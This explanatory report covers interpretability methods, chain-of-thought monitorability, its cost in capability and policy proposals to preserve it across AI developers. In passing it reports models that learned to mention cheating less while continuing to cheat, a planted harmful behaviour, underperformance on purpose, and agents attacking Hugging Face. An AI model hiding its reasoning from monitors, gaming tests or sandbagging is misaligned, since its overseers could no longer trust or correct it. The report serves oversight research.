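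The main weakness is that the descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims are more often right when they concern the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur at several positions. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model intends. Because the first copy is itself a capable language model, it may also be adding inferences instead of reporting what the activations contain. Probes and sparse autoencoders are much simpler and less able to add information in this way.

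Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this objection by editing the descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed in about half of attempts. This shows that the descriptions capture something the model uses, but not that any given sentence in them is true.

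Natural language autoencoders are much better suited to investigating a suspicious passage than to finding one, because using them on everything a model does would take too much compute. Each position takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing a 10,000-token response would take 5 million. The researchers consider anything longer impractical, and agents often write far more than that. A monitor can read a 10,000-token chain of thought once with a tiny fraction of the compute.

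### Whether larger models are harder to read

Larger models might be harder to interpret because they know more concepts and do more reasoning in each forward pass. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found mixed evidence for this in three Claude models. The descriptions for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, captured less of its activations throughout training than the descriptions for two smaller Haiku models did. But the Opus descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers expected to find, perhaps because a more capable model is also better at describing things. The researchers warn against treating this as a controlled comparison, since they spent different amounts of training on each model.

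Larger models also take more compute to read, because both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of the model. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the main stage of training the autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Training an autoencoder for a frontier model would cost far more, but only a small fraction of what the model itself cost.

Neither result shows that these methods stop working at some size. The single-word lenses have worked on models with 27 and 70 billion parameters and on Sonnet 4.5. The bigger problem with scale is probably that steps a smaller model would write out may happen within a few layers of a larger one, where a lens has to catch each of them at the right layer and position.

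### Reading models made of experts

Mixture-of-experts models have more parts to interpret, and those parts can combine in many ways. A layer that picks 8 of 128 experts for each token has about 1.4 trillion possible selections, and the next layer makes its own. To explain a single token, however, researchers need to look only at the experts the model used. To make a general claim, such as that a model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour, they would have to consider experts that may hardly ever be active. Expert selection also complicates circuit tracing, which estimates the effects of small changes. A small change can make the layer select a different expert, and the estimate won't show what that expert would have done.

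Inside the experts, however, the concepts may be easier to separate. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that the smaller the share of experts a model uses at a time, the more its internal features tend to stand for one concept each. They also found that experts specialise in groups of related concepts if the developer sets them up suitably at the start of training. A plausible reason is that an expert that handles only some kinds of text has fewer concepts to represent, so fewer have to share the same numbers. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparse models could be more interpretable without performing worse. That is only a suggestion so far, because frontier developers choose their experts for speed and capability and may not set them up this way.

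Many interpretability methods read the activations that pass between layers, so they don't depend on how a layer works inside. For example, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) successfully applied the logit lens to DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model that Google DeepMind made from Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token.

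The same paper gives an upper bound on opaque serial depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has experts, but only 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which has none. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their comparison, where the expert model had the lower bound. Engels and colleagues don't explain the difference. It could come from other parts of the design or from how the program estimates the bounds, so neither comparison shows that experts make hidden reasoning deeper or shallower. On present evidence, sparsity adds work for researchers who want to understand a whole model, but there is no good reason to think it makes individual decisions harder to read.

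### Diffusion drafts and latent tokens

DiffusionGemma shows how much a design's apparent opacity depends on what people can read. The model fills a block of text with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on a draft made of ordinary tokens and, for each position, a blend of the words it is considering. If nobody can read these blends, the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the Gemma model it came from. If people can read them, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma model. The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

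Redwood's rule would count the blends as unreadable because they aren't ordinary tokens. Engels and colleagues tested whether they can be read. They removed everything from each blend except words with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on maths, science and coding tests, so the rest wasn't necessary for those tasks. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the remaining words matched or resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one. The blends were mostly guesses about the text, with little sign of a separate line of reasoning.

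People may not be able to follow how the model got from one draft to the next, even if they can read every draft. When Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning, the model first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In another test, they asked for a series of numbers in which each depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and only then replaced it, so the finished text didn't show the digit that the calculation relied on.

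DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the original Gemma model in tests adapted from those of Guan and colleagues, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. This is partly because it writes long answers one block at a time, so later blocks must build on finished text, as in an ordinary model. Engels and colleagues caution that the result depends on design choices. Future diffusion models might be much harder to read, especially after a lot of outcome-based training.

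Models that carry their reasoning from one token to the next in activations are harder to interpret. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two of them and found that on logic problems they almost always gave the same answer without their latent reasoning. When they did need it, the researchers could recover the expected solution for up to 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the case. But an overseer usually has no expected solution to look for. Without one, the researchers could still find a chain of steps that they could verify for most correct answers, but only for a minority of incorrect ones, which are the answers an overseer would most want explained.

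Other methods may be better at detecting a specific danger. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ramjee on a Coconut-like model with a planted harmful behaviour. Probes of the model's latent reasoning detected the problem even when the output looked fine. The paper also mentions a design by Wei and colleagues that trains a translator together with the model and ties each latent step to a written one. This would give overseers something closer to a chain of thought, but the developer has to build it in from the start.

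### Looking inside the loop

Looped models may have an advantage here. Because Huginn's developers trained it with a random number of loops, its last two layers learned to turn the state after any loop into a token. Researchers can therefore see, without training a separate tool, what Huginn would have answered if it had stopped after any given loop.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this for 260 multiple-choice questions, running 30 loops on each. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first weighted all four options about equally, then favoured "fish", then switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. It made at least one such switch in 32% of cases. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and the one it switched to was correct 52% of the time. It settled on an answer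 sooner when the alternatives were obviously wrong. Cui and Ye conclude that looped models are "uniquely transparent", because anyone can watch the model switch answers.

The claim has some force, because Huginn must be able to produce an answer after any loop, whereas an ordinary model with the same number of layers can work without keeping its intermediate activations close to words. But multiple-choice questions make the readout look more informative than it is, because the four options already supply the meaning. The researchers could see that the model moved from "fish" to "echinoderm" but not why. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* compared two ways of decoding Huginn on open-ended problems. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that the two disagreed systematically, depending on which of the four looped layers the activations came from.

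Huginn is also unusual among looped models. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, decoded eight looped models after every loop. In six of them, between 76% and 89% of the tokens in an answer were already final after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% were final by then, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 loops. For most looped models, a log of the leading word after each loop would therefore mostly repeat the same word. A monitor could save effort by looking only at the tokens that changed, but it would miss a lot, because in the same six models 73% to 88% of the total change in the probabilities came after the leading word was fixed. Some of this later change is probably just growing confidence, but the log can't show whether there is more to it.

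Wang and Reid come closest to testing whether a looped model is easier to read than an equally deep ordinary one. They applied the Jacobian lens to Huginn with 16 loops (equivalent to 68 layers), an ordinary Qwen model with 64 layers, and Ouro, which loops four times through 48 layers. All three had a workspace of the kind Anthropic described. In one test, the prompt mentioned the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" without naming Italy. In the Qwen model, the lens could follow the concept of Italy across 39 layers. In Ouro, it worked within a loop but lost the concept between the second and third loops, although both contained it. Ouro's training makes it put its conclusions into a form close to words at the end of each loop, and the next loop converts them back. In Huginn, the lens reached across only about two loops, or eight layers.

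This is less of a problem than it sounds, because researchers can make a separate lens for each loop. Huginn's lenses for different loops were almost identical, so one lens can be used for many loops. Changing the concepts a looped model represents is harder. If researchers remove a concept from one of Ouro's loops, the next loop tends to rebuild it, so they have to keep removing it until the last loop. The comparison with Qwen is also limited, because the Qwen model has almost eight times as many parameters as Huginn. Looped models are easier to read at the end of each loop, where training has made their state close to words, but the results don't show that they are generally more transparent at equal depth.

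Even a perfect readout after every loop would be a poor substitute for a chain of thought. A list of likely next words can show that a model was choosing between "delete" and "keep", but a sentence can also specify which file it would delete, for whom and on what condition. A natural language autoencoder could in principle turn the state after each loop into sentences, but their accuracy would be in doubt. A written chain also has an advantage that no readout shares, because on a hard problem the model has to use the text to continue. Errors and omissions in a readout don't affect the model's reasoning, so they may go unnoticed.

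Today's looped models still write out their reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether looping makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring. The researchers ran two versions of Ouro with four, six and eight loops on eight kinds of task, which is close to the comparison that OpenAI didn't report for Astra. In stress tests that discouraged openness, more loops made the reasoning less revealing on three kinds of task. On logic problems, the smaller version's monitorability score fell from 78% with four loops to 42% with eight. The other five kinds of task showed no consistent decline. Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so running it with more may have affected its writing in ways that a model trained for eight loops would avoid, although its accuracy mostly held up.

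They also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were generally harder to monitor. The models differed in training data and other respects, and all were small. Adding loops to a given model can make the text less informative on some tasks, but a looped design doesn't by itself make a model harder to monitor than a similar ordinary one.

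## What keeping a model legible costs in capability

Reading a model's activations cannot yet replace reading its written chain of thought. A developer who wants to oversee a model therefore has to keep its written reasoning useful or build a network whose internals are easier to read. Either approach requires more computing power for the same answers or gives worse answers for the same computing power. Researchers have measured this tradeoff for some methods but have published no figures for others.

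### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The best-studied method is to replace a large model that writes little reasoning with a smaller one that writes more. OpenAI calls the downside of this substitution the monitorability tax. To study it, the company trained a family of models of increasing depth and width, the largest using about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran every model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared each model's monitorability with its average pass rate on three benchmarks covering difficult science questions, competition maths and programming contests.

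In general, a smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a large model at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more compute to answer. If the large model used that extra compute to reason for longer, it became somewhat more capable than the small one but stayed harder to monitor. Choosing the more monitorable model therefore means using more compute for equal capability or accepting less capability for equal compute. OpenAI describes the second trade as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability". Its chart marks compute multipliers for a few examples, but the company gives no general rate.

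Here is how the sums might look, with invented prices, token counts and success rates:

| Model | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low effort | 2,000 | $10 | $0.020 | 70% |
| Small, high effort | 15,000 | $2 | $0.030 | 70% |
| Large, medium effort | 3,000 | $10 | $0.030 | 73% |

The tax is a 50% higher cost if the developer wants to keep solving 70% of tasks, or a drop of three percentage points in tasks solved if it was going to spend three cents anyway. If monitoring adds $1 per million tokens, the total comes to $0.022 for the large model at low effort and $0.045 for the small one, about twice as much. Users may also wait longer. If the large model generates 100 tokens a second and the small one 200, the wait grows from 20 seconds to 75. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, though it noted that this could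 matter to some developers.

The small model in the example costs a fifth as much per token, so it is cheaper on any task where it needs less than five times as many tokens. In Raschka's comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80% more tokens than Sol, so it would cost less if its price per token were below about 56% (1/1.8) of Sol's. On tasks where the small model is cheaper overall, the tax could be zero or negative.

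OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the others, perhaps by chance. The benchmarks also resembled the training tasks, and a small model might do worse than a large one on unfamiliar work. A bigger limitation is that the swap replaces a large model running at low effort. If the large model is already reasoning for as long as is useful, smaller models may be unable to match it however long they reason. Developers would then have to give up capability on the hardest tasks, which are often the ones they built the large model for.

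Longer reasoning doesn't help every reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning makes weaker models worse at oversight and is more tiring for people to read. It therefore counts length, repetition and backtracking against a reasoning chain's legibility, and tests whether a weaker model can continue a half-finished chain. OpenAI found that longer chains were easier to monitor, but it used capable monitors, and larger monitors generally did better. A developer who has a model reason for longer may therefore also need a better monitor.

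OpenAI's method of asking a model follow-up questions about an answer it has already given could require less computation than making every answer longer, because a developer can question the model only in suspicious cases. The questions helped the monitor most when the original reasoning was short. Asking repeatedly helped more than asking once, but the questions helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. However, a model's later account of a decision may be less reliable than what it wrote while deciding.

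### Leaving the chain ungraded and unhurried

A developer can also avoid damaging the chain of thought during training by not showing it to graders and not penalising its length. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' chains of thought, but gives no figure for any resulting loss of capability. No other developer has published one either.

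Keeping a model legible could take many more tokens. In the earlier example, a developer who drops the length penalty gets a model that is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, but uses 2,000/0.9 ≈ 2,220 tokens per correct answer instead of 500/0.8 = 625, about three and a half times as many. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why a company might want the penalty, especially for easy questions where a few extra correct answers are worth little.

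Some shortening may be harmless. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing out that 2 × 2 = 4. The chain of thought is no longer a complete record of the computation, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it. In principle, a developer could save tokens by cutting only the steps that the monitor can fill in itself. But a simple length penalty applies equally to routine arithmetic and to a remark that the tests look easy to cheat.

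Ungraded reasoning may also be rambling, rude or wrong in ways that embarrass a company. Providers can hide it and show a summary, but this requires running another model and gives customers less information. Providers that leave reasoning ungraded also can't improve it directly, such as by rewarding correct intermediate steps. Nobody has published how much capability a frontier model loses as a result. Grading may improve behaviour less than it appears to, since models in the experiments by OpenAI and Google learned to mention cheating less while continuing to cheat.

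To decide whether monitorability is worth giving up capability for, a developer needs to know how much it is gaining, and measurement errors can distort that decision. One of OpenAI's tests, meant to detect models that underperform on purpose, appeared to show monitorability falling late in a reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped underperforming, so the test scores reflected random variation. A developer who believed the first result might have shortened the training run for no reason. Improving the tests takes fairly little effort by comparison. OpenAI has released much of its test suite, and Emmons and colleagues offer a grading prompt that any capable model can use to track how design changes affect legibility and coverage.

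### Networks with very few connections

A developer could design the network so that people can follow its internal computation, rather than protect the text. Anthropic researchers tried this in 2022 with softmax linear units, which strengthen the largest activations in a layer relative to the others, so that fewer units matter at once. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mainly restricted the connections instead. Their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, provides the clearest measurement of how much capability a model can lose when it is designed to be transparent.

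In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every unit in a layer is connected to every number it receives. The strengths of these connections, called weights, make up most of the model's parameters. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each unit had few connections. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, because they leave whole experts idle but use dense connections inside the active ones.

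The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it when everything else was frozen at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing just these circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, which is good evidence that the models relied on them.

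The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and records whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies this information to the place where the closing mark belongs. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Because the researchers could use their explanation to predict a failure that nobody had seen, it is much more useful than one that only accounts plausibly for a past answer.

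Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. At that ratio, matching a hypothetical dense model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and each answer would cost at least 100 times as much to generate.

Part of the penalty comes from immature training methods. For example, many units stop doing anything useful during training, and better methods could revive them. The rest comes from AI chips, which are fast because they fetch and multiply solid blocks of numbers. In a sparse model, the useful weights are scattered, so most of each block is zeros. The part of Nvidia's H100 that could pick out the useful weights one by one runs at only about a sixteenth the speed of the part that multiplies blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't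 close the gap, because fetching scattered weights takes extra wiring that leaves less room for arithmetic.

With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, larger models were more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that this is still difficult. Gao and colleagues also spent about a day of a researcher's time explaining each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models make sense individually, far more than in dense models, which may make circuits easier to explain. Even so, a circuit for planning a software project could be too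 large for anyone to understand.

Gao and colleagues don't expect to build frontier models this way. They suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators that convert activations between the two. In an early test, they changed how a small sparse model represented a quotation mark, translated the change, and made the dense model much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A second test, on punctuation in code, had a weaker effect. If the method works on large models, a developer could sell the fast dense model and use a sparse companion to study one important area, such as deception. The sparse model would then be a research expense and wouldn't affect the price of each answer.

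### Models built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs reports a much smaller penalty for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they inserted a concept bottleneck between the network's last layer and the step that scores possible tokens. The bottleneck expresses the final activations as a sum of concepts. Just over 33,000 of these have names that come from labelled training text, and the model learns about three times as many unnamed ones for itself. Anything left over goes into a remainder. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score for each token splits exactly:

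score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If a word scored 10, for instance, 6 points might come from named concepts such as "contract law", 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. In the finished base model, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of these contributions, so the share a person could read directly is smaller. The split also covers only the last step. It shows which concepts raised a word's score but not how the earlier layers produced those concepts, so a plan the network computed over many layers could still be hard to follow.

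To measure the bottleneck's effect on capability, Madsen and colleagues trained small ordinary and diffusion models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the bottleneck reduces capability by a small amount that stays fixed with scale. Their fitted curves are more favourable than that. For ordinary models, prediction error fell with compute to the power −0.060 without the bottleneck and −0.070 with it. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the models with the bottleneck would gain about 7% on the others (1000^0.01 ≈ 1.07).

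This probably won't hold at larger scales. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore have few parameters left for anything else, and some of the apparent improvement with scale comes from the list's shrinking share, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Their small models predict Steerling's error fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72, but this doesn't show how an 8-billion-parameter model without the bottleneck would have done on the same data.

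Steerling's base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size from other developers average 57.8%. The gap widens after training to follow instructions, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five competitors averaging 45.4%. The competitors used about 2 to 16 times as much training compute, which could explain much of the difference. Some of Steerling's weakness also came from ordinary mistakes. Its training text contained too little maths and code, and a poorly chosen schedule hid too many words from the model late in training. The comparison shows that a model of this kind can be useful, but the reduction in its scores due to interpretability could be close to zero or several points.

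One experiment suggests that full transparency would reduce capability further. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder from a smaller model, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. Capability fell enough that they kept the remainder.

The estimate of training compute also leaves out the work needed to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts. A company that trained on ten times as much text would have about ten times as much to label. The bottleneck's share of the parameters should fall below 1% in a frontier model, but only if the list of concepts stays the same. A list of a million named concepts would be about 30 times as long, which would make the bottleneck roughly as large as the rest of an 8-billion-parameter model. Frontier models may well need longer lists, since they cover more subjects.

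Later training can also undo some of the benefit. Instruction training raised the share of each prediction that came from concepts, but it made named and unnamed concepts overlap more than at any earlier reported checkpoint. A developer would have to keep checking the concepts throughout training.

### Giving up latent reasoning and deep loops

A developer who avoids looped or latent designs gives up whatever those designs would have gained. Nobody has published a figure for this loss in a frontier model. The best available estimate is *SMELT*'s saving of 6.8% to 18% in training compute. A company that gives up an 18% saving needs 1/(1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.22 times as much compute as a competitor that takes it, or 22% more. At the lower end, it needs about 7% more. If the full-bandwidth transformer's saving of a quarter held at scale, avoiding feedback between tokens would require about a third more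 training compute.

These figures depend on how strict the developer is. On present evidence, a company that used two loops and ruled out twenty would give up very little, mainly the chance to benefit if someone found a way to make deep loops worthwhile. Giving up latent reasoning could cost more. If a frontier model could use invented tokens to shorten its reasoning twelvefold on long tasks, a company that kept to English would pay far more for every answer. No published result shows that such shortening is possible.

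### What a legible model saves

Legible models also save their developers money. According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring to catch cheating by models in training and by agents used inside the company. A developer that finds a broken test early can repair it before the model spends weeks learning to exploit it. OpenAI also found that letting a monitor reason longer improved its performance faster when it could see o4-mini's chain of thought than when it could see only o4-mini's actions and answers. A company that gives up readable reasoning may therefore have to spend more on other kinds of monitoring to reach the same level of safety, if that is possible at all.

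For customers, whether readable reasoning is worth its price depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent costs $1 per task, readable reasoning adds 10 cents, and an unnoticed mistake costs $500 to put right. The reasoning pays for itself if it prevents at least one such mistake in every 5,000 tasks. That could easily be the case for a bank or a hospital, but someone asking for a dinner recipe would probably choose the cheaper model.

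The commercial case for readable internals is weaker so far, because customers may not pay much for an explanation of a mistake if it doesn't help to fix it. Madsen and colleagues present Steerling's concepts as a way to correct behaviour without retraining, by strengthening or weakening a concept as the model generates text. When they tested the base model before its final round of training, this steering brought out a chosen concept more strongly than prompting for it, but the writing was considerably worse. The final round included training on this kind of steering and improved both scores, though the writing was still less fluent than with a prompt. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study of Steerling-8B and an ordinary Qwen model, concludes that such methods can't correct a model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect.

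### Which costs grow, and what competition allows

A fixed percentage is easier for a company to plan for than a cost that rises with each generation of models. The evidence on this is thin for every method:

| Method | Measured price | Likely change with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | More compute per answer or slightly lower capability, with no general rate | Grows if small models fall further behind |
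| Ungraded chain, no length penalty | None published | Grows with the length of tasks |
| Weight-sparse network | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Unknown beyond small models |
| Concept bottleneck | 4% of parameters at 8 billion, with the loss of capability not isolated | Falls if the list of concepts stays fixed, but labelling grows with the text |
| No looped layers | About 7% to 22% more training compute in models up to 54 billion parameters | Unknown |
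| No latent reasoning | None at frontier scale | Unknown, and possibly large |

The monitorability tax probably grows for a company that wants to match the best model available. Better pretraining lets large models do more without writing out their reasoning, so a small model has to make up a larger gap with written reasoning. In the invented example, the small model needed 7.5 times as many tokens and cost 50% more. If the next large model were equally concise but twice as hard to match, the small one might need 15 times as many tokens and cost three times as much. But small models are improving too, so the tax may fall from year to year for a company that only needs a fixed level of capability.

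How much a company can afford to spend on keeping a model legible depends on its profit margin and its competitors. Suppose it charges $1 for a task that costs 70 cents to provide. A 10% increase in costs would reduce its profit from 30 cents to 23, which it could accept for the sake of safety or reputation. A 50% increase would raise the cost to $1.05, so the company would lose money unless it raised its price. If it had to match a competitor's price of 75 cents, even the 10% increase would cause a loss. Extra training costs are easier to bear than extra costs per answer, because a company with many customers can spread them over many tasks.

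Based on these numbers, a developer could probably leave its models' chains of thought ungraded and avoid very deep loops without an agreement with its competitors. It might also use smaller models with longer reasoning for sensitive work, where customers have their own reasons to pay. No company could sell a weight-sparse frontier model at a competitive price. Concept bottlenecks could prove practical, but to find out, someone would have to train a large model with and without one on the same data.

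OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that paying the monitorability tax might become necessary as its models improved and took on more important work. But nine months later it released Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Customers can still buy more reasoning by choosing a higher effort setting, but that leaves the decision to people who pay for every extra token and get only part of the benefit.

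## Proposals to protect legibility under competition

A developer that keeps its models legible bears the burden alone, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. All developers might gain if everyone kept to designs that people can monitor, but each may abandon them for fear that a rival will do so first. Proposed remedies include industry norms, public reporting and regulation. Which could work depends on how much a developer gains by switching to designs that are harder to monitor and how much harm the switch does.

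### When holding back is a dilemma

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, each earn 10 units of profit with legible models, and either can switch to an opaque design. With invented figures, a switch has these effects:

1. The developer that switches saves 1 unit in costs.
2. It wins 3 units of business from its rival, unless the rival switches too.
3. Each developer loses 2 units for every opaque design in use, its own or its rival's, because of accidents, lost trust and stricter regulation.

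| | B stays legible | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A stays legible | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| A goes opaque | A 12, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 2 units more by going opaque, whatever the other does, so both switch and earn 7 units, although each would have earned 10 if neither had switched.

Let s be what a developer saves by switching to an opaque design, g the business it gains from a rival that stays legible, and h the harm that each opaque design does to each developer. A developer gains by switching if s + g > h, and both developers are better off if neither switches than if both do when 2h > s. They face a dilemma only when both conditions hold.

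If the harm h is greater than s + g, legibility survives without any agreement. With a harm of 5 units instead of 2, a developer that switched alone would earn 9 instead of 10. If the saving s is greater than 2h, both developers prefer the opaque design. With a saving of 5 units and the original harm of 2, each would earn 11 if both switched, so they would have no reason to agree not to. The public could still lose, because these profits leave out most of the harm to other people, and only a government would then have much reason to intervene.

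Suppose a taboo makes a developer that goes opaque alone lose another 3 units to criticism, which fades once both have switched. Switching alone now yields 9, so neither developer would move first, but each would follow the other. To stay legible, each needs only assurance that the other will too. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) hope that shared reporting would provide this assurance. In the original dilemma, assurance isn't enough, because a developer gains by switching even when its rival is certain to stay legible. The penalty for switching would have to exceed 2 units, or 4 if inspectors caught only half of all violations.

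Nobody knows the real payoffs, but there is some evidence. OpenAI has its own reason to keep its models legible. According to Davies and Bearman, the company has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. OpenAI has since announced that it is expanding this monitoring. The gain from switching to a model with only a few loops looks small, since avoiding those loops takes perhaps 7% to 22% more training compute.

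The efficiency gain could be far larger for full latent reasoning, or neuralese. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reports that the *Policy Options* team asked some technically minded safety researchers how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time AI matches people at most intellectual work. The median answer was ten times, but answers varied enormously. The paper also suggests that companies probably could not agree to hold back if the gain were more than about threefold. These are guesses about designs that nobody has built at scale, but they show why an agreement on two loops might be easy and one on neuralese very hard.

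Developers also openly make their safety precautions depend on what their rivals do. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

### The supposed red line

Adler said OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines, which is something like the taboo in the example. If companies had put that red line in writing, it would be easier to single out the first to cross it. None of the documents that developers had produced by then includes one.

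The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues has around forty authors, and TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon among their employers. But the group wrote as researchers, not on behalf of their companies, and only recommended that developers "consider" how their decisions affect monitorability.

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of 27 January 2026 is the closest thing to an industry position. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, and avoid training the chain to "look nice". Both recommendations begin with "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override them. It also proposes standard tests, with results in model cards "as appropriate", and suggests that a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly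 more capable but much less legible. The brief is not binding and includes no way to check compliance. Astra may not conflict with the recommendation on architecture, since a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 still needs text for long calculations.

OpenAI had made firmer promises about training and reporting, but they do not cover architecture. When it published the CoT-Control results in March 2026, it referred to its "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. It also promised to report controllability alongside monitorability in system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It did so when it released Astra, even though the results were unfavourable.

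Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, confirm that limits on architecture were still under discussion. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to prevent a loss of monitorability. They add that The Information's article undermined their work on limits for designs that nobody can monitor. Adler's red line seems to have been something that safety researchers expected but companies had not yet promised.

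### Standards that companies could adopt

Kahn quotes a reply in which Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard that would "arrest the slide into oblivion" or, better still, start a "race to the top". A limit on hidden depth would help arrest the slide. A public ranking of models by monitorability might start the race, because a company could win customers by improving its position. Kokotajlo said political will would not be enough without "thoughtful technical specifications". He did not supply them, so his proposal leaves open who would have to comply and who would check.

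Under a stricter rule in the open letter, companies that rely on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. The rule covers training as well as architecture, which avoids the main weakness of a rule about loops. But Pachocki and his co-authors found in November that better pretraining increases what a model can do without a chain of thought, so the letter's rule, applied literally, could stop a company from training a better conventional model. Balesni also backed a narrower proposal to avoid neuralese. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes him describing it as among the most important things the industry could do to lower the risk that AI kills everyone.

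Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who both worked on the 2025 position paper, propose a middle course in an essay for the DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they want to preserve transparent architectures through commitments or possibly regulation, and to examine training methods more closely for incentives toward opacity. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows far more about its design than anyone outside. It also allows new architectures that turn out to be harmless, but it is difficult to decide what evidence would be enough.

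### Reporting how monitorable a model is

Davies and Bearman ask developers to publish measurements and leave them free to choose their designs. The first version of their paper, which Davies and Oliver Guest presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, combined outside access to the chain of thought with four indicators:

1. Naturalness, or the proportion of the reasoning tokens that are in human language.
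2. Faithfulness, from a set of tests for different ways in which the text can misrepresent the computation.
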